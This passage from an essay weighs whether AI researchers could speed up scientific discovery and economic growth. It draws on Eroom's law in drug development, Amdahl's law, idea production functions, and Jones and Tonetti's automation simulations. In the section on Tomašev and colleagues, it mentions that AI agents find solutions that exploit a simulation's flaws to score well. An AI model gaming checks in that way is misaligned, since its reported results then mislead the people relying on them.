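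Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. Writing a hit would be very hard if every new song had to beat the Beatles, the Beatles' records were free and nobody ever tired of them. New drugs face similar competition from old ones whose patents have expired. Second, regulators have become more cautious, tightening the rules after each drug scandal and seldom relaxing them. Third, companies tended to add staff and projects when research was going well, without getting much more output. Finally, the industry put too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening as ways of finding drugs that work in people.

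In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell gives most weight to competition from old drugs. Generics, the unbranded copies sold after a patent expires, often cost about a tenth as much as the original. They made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. Nearly all antibiotics reached the market before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new drug of either kind has to beat cheap, effective ones. Companies have moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has failed more often. The older drugs benefit patients with treatable diseases, but their success is part of the reason for the fall in new drugs per research dollar.

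### Why better tools did not bring more drugs

The decline is puzzling because so many of the tools improved, DNA sequencing most of all. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list others in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s, and the hours of work needed to determine a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold over 50 years. They argue that either something powerful cancelled these gains or many of them were illusory.

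Scannell and Bosley's explanation starts from the cost of failure, which makes up most of the cost of a successful drug. A company tests thousands of candidates in cells and animals and chooses a few for human trials. The important property of a test is its predictive validity, meaning how closely its ranking of the candidates matches how they would rank in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure this as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means the test is no better than chance.

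Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients, and a company takes forward the top-scoring one in every 1,000 it screens. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, as in the main version of their model, the chosen candidate's chance of working is as follows.

| Candidates screened for each one chosen | Correlation with results in patients | Chance that the chosen one works |
|---|---|---|
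| 1,000 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 15% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates. In the last row, the company screens a hundred times as many candidates as at the start, but with a slightly worse test, and gains almost nothing. Few laboratories would notice so small a drop, because they cannot measure the correlation precisely. Adding more tests doesn't make up for poor ones. In an example from the paper, where one candidate in ten is good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good one for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70.

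Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test has become worse because good tests become unnecessary once they succeed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well. They led to effective drugs, which became cheap generics, and companies lost their reason to use those models again. The poor models stayed in use because the diseases they represent remained uncured. Many mid-20th-century drugs also came from testing compounds directly on patients, which was slow and often ethically appalling but did not rely on animals to predict human results.

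The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. *When Quality Beats Quantity* shows that a modest fall in validity could produce Eroom's law, but not that it did. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that 75 to 90% of laboratory results from leading journals fail when other scientists repeat the experiments, and that only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomised trials in people. Those figures suggest that present methods are unreliable, but they don't show whether the methods of 1960 were better. Drug candidates fail more often in trials now than in the 1970s, which fits the hypothesis but would also happen if the remaining diseases were harder to treat.

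### What this means for cheap thinking

Sequencing shows why a field shouldn't be judged by its fastest-improving tool. If an input accounts for 1% of the cost of a new drug, making it free saves 1%, unless it also helps companies avoid failures. Some claims for AI rely too heavily on one such tool. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in the Google DeepMind essay *A new golden age of discovery*, point out that finding one protein's structure by experiment can take years and cost about $100,000, whereas 200 million structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold system are available free. That is a real achievement, but finding structures had already become a thousand times easier during the decades when the number of new drugs per dollar was falling, so further improvement there will not by itself reverse the trend.

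Sequencing may still have helped, since the decline might have been steeper without it. AI could help more, because sequencing machines only read DNA, while a capable AI researcher could work on whichever step was causing most of the failures. It could investigate why results in mice often don't hold in people, design a better model from human tissue, or advise a company to drop a weak idea before trials. If such advice raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 10% to 20%, the cost of trials per approved drug would halve.

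Scannell is doubtful that this will happen quickly. AI needs data that resemble the problem, and for diseases that lack good treatments, the data come from the same poor disease models that have failed to find drugs. Companies also have less incentive to improve these models than to develop molecules. They can patent a molecule, but once a trial shows that a new disease model was right, competitors can use the discovery without having paid for it. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that, by Scannell's account, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Cheaper chemistry would add to that number. Scannell wrote before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and the description of AI as mostly pattern recognition is now outdated. The argument about missing data holds up better, because even a more capable AI cannot learn things about people from a mouse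 experiment if the data don't contain that information.

### Whether the decline has stopped

Eroom's law stopped holding in about 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and the number has roughly doubled since. It varies from year to year. The agency's main drug centre approved 37 in 2022, the fewest since 2016, then 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. If research spending had stayed constant, a doubling would have undone one of the nearly seven halvings in drugs per dollar since 1950. Spending has risen, so the recovery is smaller.

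Some of the recovery comes from measuring output by the number of drugs rather than the number of patients they can treat. Scannell notes that the newer drugs each suit fewer people, partly because companies have concentrated on rare diseases. These are also the diseases for which genetics has most improved predictive validity. When a fault in a single gene causes an illness, researchers can build the same fault into cells or animals and identify the patients who have it. Cheap sequencing has therefore begun to help drug research, but decades after the first sequencing machines and mainly for diseases with simple biology, while common diseases that involve many genes have benefited much less.

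### Nature, institutions or bad measurement

Critics have questioned whether the numbers show a decline. A count of new drugs gives a COVID-19 vaccine that protected billions of people the same weight as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. Scannell accepts this, and adds that a drug approved in the 1960s had to pass a much weaker test than one approved now. Better quality could therefore explain part of the fall in drugs per dollar. It could explain all of the fall only if the average drug of 2010 were about a hundred times as valuable as the average drug of 1950, even though the middle of the century produced most antibiotics. Better quality can't explain the decline in research productivity for chips, because progress there is measured by the number of transistors.

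Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, questioning why a constant percentage gain should be the standard for whether ideas are getting "harder" to find. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A researcher in 2014 achieved about 165,000 times as much as one in 1971 if measured by the density added each year, but only an eighteenth as much if measured by percentage growth. Both descriptions are correct, but the percentage is the right measure for judging the optimistic claims about AI because those claims are about doubling times and improvement rates.

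Others accept the decline but blame the way people organise research. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, in Works in Progress, argues that science need not keep slowing, after describing the usual view that engineers made the easy improvements to chips first and now need more effort for each gain. Scannell and Bosley have complained that talk of "low-hanging fruit" is often circular, because people judge how difficult a discovery was by how much it cost. Possible human causes include cautious regulators, weak rewards for building better disease models, and longer training. John Van Reenen, one of the four economists behind the chip figures, told MIT Sloan that researchers now take longer to reach the necessary level of education. Griffin and colleagues call this the burden of knowledge and think AI is well suited to relieving it, since a model can search far more of the literature than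 any person can read.

The evidence suggests that research productivity has fallen for different reasons in different fields. Institutions explain a good deal of the fall in medicine, where regulators, patents and the price of old drugs all shape what companies attempt. They explain much less of it in chips, where research productivity fell for four decades even though nobody needs a licence to make a denser chip and firms in several countries have competed fiercely to do it. For chips, at least, it seems safer to assume that each discovery makes the next one harder, and to accept the 10,000-fold rise in effort that goes with that assumption.

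### How much effort AI could supply

A 10,000-fold rise is out of reach for human researchers, but perhaps not for AI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 10-fold a year. They multiply the yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), then round the result down from about 11. At that rate effective compute grows 18-fold in 15 months, a rise that took the chip industry's research effort more than four decades. Over ten years it would grow 10 billion-fold. If investment stopped growing, the cost of a given AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year on their estimate, or about a million-fold in a decade.

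Over a full decade, both figures are far above the 10,000 needed. If the trends lasted only five years, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold, just ten times what is needed. With flat investment, it would grow only about 1,000-fold in that time, which is too little. The true margin is also smaller because effective compute is not the same as research effort. Genewein and colleagues note that better models may need much more computing power for each task, and that AI companies may use much of the new capacity to develop AI. They also expect tasks only people can do to become bottlenecks.

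Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by converting research spending into a number of researchers, but that spending also paid for factories' test equipment, laboratory animals and clinical trials. A ten-thousandfold increase in thinking would therefore increase research effort, by their measure, by less than that. In mathematics the two increases would be nearly equal. In medicine, most of the money goes to candidate treatments that fail, and the number of patients willing to join a trial will not grow tenfold a year, so extra thinking has to make experiments more informative or replace some of them.

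## How far AI researchers could speed up discovery

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years rests on an argument about what holds research back. Economists often ask how much more one extra worker or machine would produce if everything else stayed the same. Hiring more pilots, for example, does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon, and he calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence.

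### Amodei's argument

Amodei lists five things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. Physical processes such as cell growth take time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a much cleverer physicist could do little except help to build a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially, so even a vast increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. People also limit progress through laws, habits and the ethics of experiments. The last limit is set by the laws of physics, which require, for example, a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information.

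Amodei expects most of these limits to be severe at first and to ease as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might develop a test in cells that gives researchers the information they now get from live animals. Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, direct robots or human staff to run them, and invent new ways of measuring.

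Amodei's central claim is that biology depends on about one major discovery a year, and that these arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for observing living things or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR, new kinds of microscope, genome sequencing and optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often, and that most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

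If major discoveries account for half of all progress in biology and come ten times as often, while routine work produces the other half at its old pace, biology as a whole speeds up only 5.5 times. For biology to speed up tenfold, the routine work would have to accelerate too.

### Does skill limit discovery?

Amodei gives three reasons to think that a shortage of skill limits major discoveries more than slow experiments do. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. And the successful projects were often small and improvised, and few people expected much from them.

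Some scientists have made more than one major discovery, which is good evidence that discovery isn't pure luck. If 100 major discoveries were spread at random among 100,000 biologists, the chance of anyone making two would be only about 5%. But a scientist who has made one big discovery also attracts money, equipment and the best students, which make a second more likely. Amodei does not separate this advantage from skill, which matters because AI would supply the skill but not the laboratory.

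CRISPR is Amodei's main example of delay, but for most of the 25 years between its discovery and its use as a tool, nobody knew what it did. Biologists first noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that the system defends bacteria against them. Researchers turned it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA just five years later. The 2005 finding does support Amodei, because researchers made it by comparing sequences in databases, which AI could have done as soon as the databases held enough of them.

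Amodei gives a different reason for the delay to mRNA vaccines, which is that they lacked support from other scientists. Better judgement among funders might have fixed that, but more ideas would not have. The first human genome sequence, also on his list, is an exception to the pattern of small budgets, since it took an international project 13 years and about $3 billion.

All three reasons suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded. Amodei lists discoveries that worked, but not the small, unfashionable projects that failed or the curious bacterial sequences that turned out to be useless. Suppose one small project in 1,000 leads to a major discovery. Each discovery then takes 1,000 projects on average, and making ten times as many discoveries requires either running ten times as many projects or choosing projects that are ten times as likely to succeed.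 A fairer test would start with ideas that looked as promising in advance as CRISPR did, and count how many worked.

Past growth in the number of researchers is another way to test how much AI researchers could speed up discovery. The American policy institute EIG points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that economies have already added a great many researchers, which complicates models in which more researchers mean more growth. In medicine, for example, research productivity fell as research effort grew.

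Optimists can reply that the added researchers were not the kind who make major discoveries. The most able people tend to enter research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. The economists Ekerdt and Wu, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, attribute about half of the apparent diminishing returns from adding researchers to this decline. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability in this way, because each copy is as able as the last.

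The growing burden of knowledge also holds human researchers back. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, describes a study of how far scientists' papers and patents stray from their earlier work. The study found that work is less influential the further it strays, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. This is a stronger argument for Amodei's claim than his list of successes, because AI could remove this handicap.

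### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei limits his estimate of the speedup to roughly tenfold because of latency, the time it takes to run experiments and build instruments no matter how much thought is available. He believes that many, perhaps most, major discoveries are independent of one another, so AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. But a century of progress in one year would require too many things to work the first time.

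Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast as a century in one. The two views are consistent only if most of the delay comes once, at the start. Suppose the first results take two years and progress then runs at 200 times its old pace. There would be no progress in the first year, but 1,000 years' worth by the end of the seventh. If each discovery instead has to wait two years for the one before it, only five can follow one another in ten years, even if AI makes each round of discovery much broader.

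The history of CRISPR illustrates how long such chains can take. After the sequences were first reported in 1987, biologists had to work out what they did, turn the system into an editing tool, and develop a treatment, which regulators first approved in 2023. If each of these three steps had taken an assumed minimum of two years, the chain would have taken 6 years instead of 36, a sixfold speed-up. Any number of other chains could run at the same time.

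### Amdahl's law and what it leaves out

Computer designers have a formula for what happens when only part of a process gets faster. It is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of a project's original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so the 1 − p term is unchanged.

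| Share of time that AI accelerates (p) | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A ten-year project might involve three years of thinking and seven of laboratory work. Unlimited intelligence would eliminate the three years of thinking, making the project 1.43 times faster. Making the thinking 10 times faster would achieve most of that gain, so speeding it up further would add little. For the whole project to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up tasks that take up at least 90% of its time.

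However, Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes, not the number that finish each year. Suppose a field completes one of these ten-year projects every year. Suppose AI then makes the thinking instant and supplies enough ideas to start ten projects a year, and somebody builds ten times as many laboratories. The extra projects begin to finish after seven years, so the field completes 40 projects in the first decade instead of 10, and 100 in every decade after that.

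The formula also leaves out failure. Suppose a team tries ten-year projects one after another and one in ten succeeds, so that the average wait for a success is 100 years. If AI removes the thinking time, leaving seven years of laboratory work, and chooses well enough that one project in two succeeds, the average wait falls to 14 years. Most of that sevenfold gain comes from choosing better projects. AI could also shorten the experiments themselves. If a new test in cells cut the seven laboratory years to one, each project would take one year instead of ten, a tenfold speed-up without extra laboratories or better choices.

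Amdahl's law is therefore a poor guide to the limits of a whole field, but it does show where large gains must come from. In these examples, every gain beyond 1.43-fold comes from more laboratories, fewer failures or quicker experiments. Fewer failures and quicker experiments depend on finding laboratory tests that predict what happens in people, which drug researchers have struggled to do for decades.

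### MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also arrive at the figure of a century of progress in a decade, but they do so by comparing the growth of AI research effort with that of human research effort, not from a list of past discoveries. They informally measure AI effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make an equivalent contribution.

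Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. An estimate for AI research effort multiplies two growth rates. The first is effective compute for training, which grows at least tenfold a year, and the estimate rests on the assumption that developers use this gain to run models of the same ability at a tenth of the cost. The second is the computing hardware available for running models, which grows 2.5-fold a year. The result is that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or about 600 times the human growth rate.

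The figure of 600 compares growth rates, and fast growth from a tiny base adds little. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start their calculation when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they think is fairly likely to happen within a decade or two. They give two scenarios for the following ten years. In the conservative one, power shortages stop training runs from growing, other trends slow down, and AI effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, AI speeds up its own development, and effort rises a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

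They then apply a discount for diminishing returns, using a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α·S^λ·A^(−β).

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. It is set at 0.75, so 100 times the effort yields about 32 times the research. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25% a year.

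To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, since the field now uses up ideas ten times as fast. Ten years of that growth multiply effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Doubling effort every year, which multiplies it about a thousandfold over the decade, would also be enough. In the conservative scenario the increase is far larger, and would bring an estimated 300-plus years of progress in the decade. It also exceeds the 10,000-fold rise that the history of computer chips suggests would be needed, since research effort there had to grow faster than 4% a year.

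So far, the calculation counts only thinking. To include equipment and physical labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse define research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. The exponent 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If P does not grow, thinking has to increase about 7,000-fold over the decade, which they round up to 10,000. They compare this with a "ten billion-fold" rise in the conservative scenario, but their table gives ten million, which is still a thousand times the rounded requirement. With P fixed, their equation gives about 170 years of progress in the decade.

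Because the equation multiplies C and P, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another and is 1 in this equation. Below 1, a shortage of either input limits total research effort, however much there is of the other. If σ were 0.5, research effort would follow Amdahl's law with p at 0.7, and unlimited thinking could raise it only 3.3-fold. After the discount for duplication, technology would improve about 2.5 times as fast. The value of σ therefore matters far more than whether AI effort grows ten-million-fold or ten-billion-fold.

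MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable version, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that their case is then no longer clear.

Their main defence is that AI would make much better use of laboratories. If a shortage of experiments limited progress, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing them and analysing the results. People could move from desk work to running experiments, and robots could later join them. AI could also reanalyse old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations.

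In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are more cautious about old data and simulations. Past records reveal correlations, but without further assumptions they cannot show what a new treatment or process would cause. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well by exploiting a simulation's flaws. The researchers recommend using simulations to discard weak ideas before testing the rest. Without major investment in laboratories, they expect easily generated ideas to accumulate faster than laboratories can test them.

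### Bottlenecks inside research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this disagreement by dividing research into tasks. In the model, progress depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the tasks depend on one another. Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated that dependence in hundreds of scientific and technical fields from how teams' results vary with their members. In the median field, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which is lower when tasks depend more on one another, was about 0.5. At that value, making half of the tasks infinitely productive only doubles the rate of progress if the resources for the other half stay the same.

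The gains are larger in the full model because a laboratory can move the money AI saves to its remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, the maximum speed-up is the square of the one in Amdahl's law. If half of the laboratory's spending becomes unnecessary, for example, the remaining tasks receive twice as much money, and progress becomes four times as fast instead of twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to make about 68% of the research budget unnecessary, compared with 90% of research time under Amdahl's law.

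About a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials rather than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of what they do, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over human work makes a much bigger difference. If AI also did a quarter of the tasks that people now do, discovery could speed up at most fourfold. The limit would be tenfold if AI did a little over half of those tasks, and 225-fold if it did 90%. These figures generously assume that every microscope and particle accelerator also becomes infinitely productive. If equipment and materials stayed as they are, the same formula would give a limit of ninefold, even if AI did every human task perfectly and at no cost.

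Jones thinks the history of research tools suggests that bottlenecks strongly limit progress. Statistical software takes seconds to do a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times faster since. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, which helps with only one of many steps in designing a drug.

The optimists' best reply is that these tools each did one narrow job, whereas Amodei's powerful AI would do everything a person can do remotely. In Jones's model, the share of tasks AI can do matters most, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about how large that share will be. Jones's estimate of σ also comes from comparing people working with existing methods. Over ten years, researchers can replace a slow task with a different one, as Amodei hopes they will with animal experiments, and the estimate would then understate what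 AI could achieve.

The share of research tasks that AI can do varies greatly between fields. Jones, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects far larger gains in mathematics and software than in drug development and particle physics. The share also varies between stages of research. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find strong returns to design tools such as AlphaFold and subtler returns to tools that suggest questions. They consider human judgement indispensable where data are sparse.

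### The speed of adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for the limits outside the laboratory. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier general technologies such as electricity. In a slide presentation of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from the development of products and from their spread through society. In their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two argue that the benefits come when people use AI, not when companies develop it. They expect the argument to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems.

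They also think that slow adoption holds back AI itself. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the idea in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. Developers of a self-driving car have to wait for it to meet real conditions, and fail in some of them, before they can correct the failures. The public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that each round of improvement in AI would then have to wait until people had widely adopted the previous one.

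Second Thoughts also describes a reply, that an AI with superhuman coding ability may have gained general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work with little feedback. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that a gradual start does not make AI similar to earlier technologies.

The objection that slow adoption will hold back discovery is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. The 2026 AI proof about fluid motion, for example, did not depend on public adoption. Laboratories can also adopt AI much sooner than whole societies, and a company that owns both an AI system and an automated laboratory can connect them without anyone else's permission. The objection is much stronger where engineers learn from products in use. AI may propose a better battery in an afternoon, but engineers cannot fully know how it ages in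 cars until drivers have used it for years.

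## Economic models of whether the gains would compound

Faster discovery compounds only if each round of discoveries speeds up the next round of research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In 2026, two teams applied economists' standard equation for these opposing effects to AI and got very different results. In one team's model, American incomes in 2060 are about 15% higher than they would otherwise have been, while in the other's, growth becomes infinite within six years.

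### The idea production function

Economists call the equation the idea production function:

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ.

This is MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation in different notation. Q is the stock of useful ideas, dQ/dt is how fast the stock grows, R is research input, including people, computers and laboratories, and q is a constant for the general productivity of research. The exponent λ again allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and equals 1 if they never do. The exponent φ, which is 1 − β in their version, measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas mostly help researchers find more, and negative if researchers have used up the easy ones.

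Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and φ at −2, following Bloom and colleagues' estimates of falling research productivity. Dividing both sides by Q then gives

growth rate of Q = q·R/Q³.

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research input has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate. If research input stays constant, the growth rate falls towards zero. If research input grows by 3% a year, growth in the stock of ideas settles at 1% a year, which is how Jones and Tonetti describe the recent past.

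A third outcome is possible if new ideas raise research input. If each doubling of ideas makes research input four times as large, growth still slows, because constant growth requires an eightfold rise. With a sixteenfold rise, the growth rate doubles whenever the stock of ideas doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the second takes 20 and the third 10, and the total never passes 80 years. The equation then gives an infinite number of ideas at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. This is the extreme form of explosive growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

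Something like this loop may have operated for most of human history. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed a larger population. The loop weakened once richer families chose to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers.

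Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled this possibility in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage in a long process of machines taking over tasks from people. In their model, growth can explode if machines take over every task in both production and research. If some tasks remain with people, those tasks may hold growth back however good the machines become. Charles Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, has since tried to quantify this effect.

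### Weak links

Kremer named his O-ring theory of production after the rubber seals that stiffened in the cold and leaked, causing the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. A task is a weak link if production cannot do without it, so that its slow improvement limits production as a whole. Every task is a weak link when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if AI made one part of the economy infinitely productive and everything else stayed as it was. Let Y₁ be the output of the tasks AI takes over and Y₀ the output of the rest. With a standing for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1, the standard way to combine them into total output Y is

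Y^(−a) = α₀·Y₀^(−a) + α₁·Y₁^(−a),

where α₀ and α₁ are weights for the importance of each group. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of spending. If the AI tasks have a share s, the first term therefore makes up 1 − s of the total. Now let Y₁ grow without limit. Its exponent is negative, so the second term shrinks to zero, and Y^(−a) falls to 1 − s times its old value. Solving for Y gives

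new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this, or one-third of the economy, pays for cognitive work that a person could do remotely. The table shows how much output would rise in these two cases, and in a third in which machines do 95% of everything with infinite productivity.

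| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Nearly everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and round the gain from cognitive work down slightly to 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes the version that Charles Jones published that summer and gives a gain of 19% from replacing half of all inputs, which matches the formula if σ is 0.2.

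These gains look small next to an infinite improvement, partly because the calculation assumes that people who used to do cognitive work don't take up other work. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks without becoming less productive, the 19% gain would become about 78%. Few accountants could immediately work as electricians, so the gain in the first years probably lies between the two figures. Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let people move between tasks.

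Their first piece of evidence for a low σ is economists' estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Recent estimates of that elasticity run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those estimates also include firms' ability to hand new tasks to machines. Their second is business spending on computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

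The evidence from computers shows that more computing was a poor substitute for the work computers could not do. It leaves open how much of that work there was and how quickly AI will reduce it. These questions matter more once the model allows machines to take on new tasks.

National income is also a narrow measure of what people want from research. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health might matter more to people than AI's effect on total output. A cheap pill that prevented most heart disease could add years to millions of lives while adding little to measured output, so a small figure in the table does not rule out a large gain in medicine.

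### Two simulations of the coming decades

To see what happens as machines take over more tasks, Jones and Tonetti first measured how fast this had happened in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. Across private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which they call the automation rate.

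From this and the official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most growth came from moving work from people to these faster-improving machines. If machines had taken over none of the tasks people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of tasks "heroic", and the result depends heavily on it. Halving the automation rate reduces the gap from 3.6 points to 0.1.

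Their model of the future adds feedback from output to research. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the new ideas make machines more productive. When machines become cheaper than people at a task, firms automate it. The same machines take over tasks in research and in ordinary production. Output then rises, which increases spending on research.

In one simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, machines in every sector improve as they have in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti called the second case "A.I. as a break with the past" in their paper of March 29, 2026. Charles Jones renamed it "Moore's Law Everywhere" and updated the numbers in his slides of May 1, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The table's income figures come from the slides, and its long-run results come from the March paper.

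| | Automation continues as in the past | Moore's Law Everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement in machines | about 4% a year | about 10% a year |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the 2% trend | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with the 2% trend | 1.15 times | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Long run, if people always do 3% of tasks | growth falls to about 0.5% a year | growth falls to about 0.5% a year |
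| Long run, if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | growth rises to 19% a year | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Long run, if machines take over every task | growth explodes after 2100 | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

The estimates have changed between drafts, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. An earlier version by Jones and Tonetti estimated that income in 2060 would be 19% above trend if automation continues as in the past. The March paper put the figure at 13%, and the May slides put it at 15%.

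In Moore's Law Everywhere, income per person grows by 4.7% a year at the start, in about 2020, by 7.3% in 2030 and by 13.0% in 2040. American incomes have grown far more slowly than 4.7% a year since 2020, so it is better to count the years from when machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. Growth then reaches 13% after about 20 years, and income becomes infinite after nearly 40.

Charles Jones's simulation also assumes slower progress than its name suggests. Its machines initially improve at about 10% a year, which doubles their productivity every seven years. That is close to the historical pace of solar panels and far below the 35% annual growth in transistor density. The computer industry as a whole improved more slowly than its chips, since people still had to design, assemble and sell the machines. If every technology kept pace with transistors, the world would be much stranger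 than the one Jones simulates.

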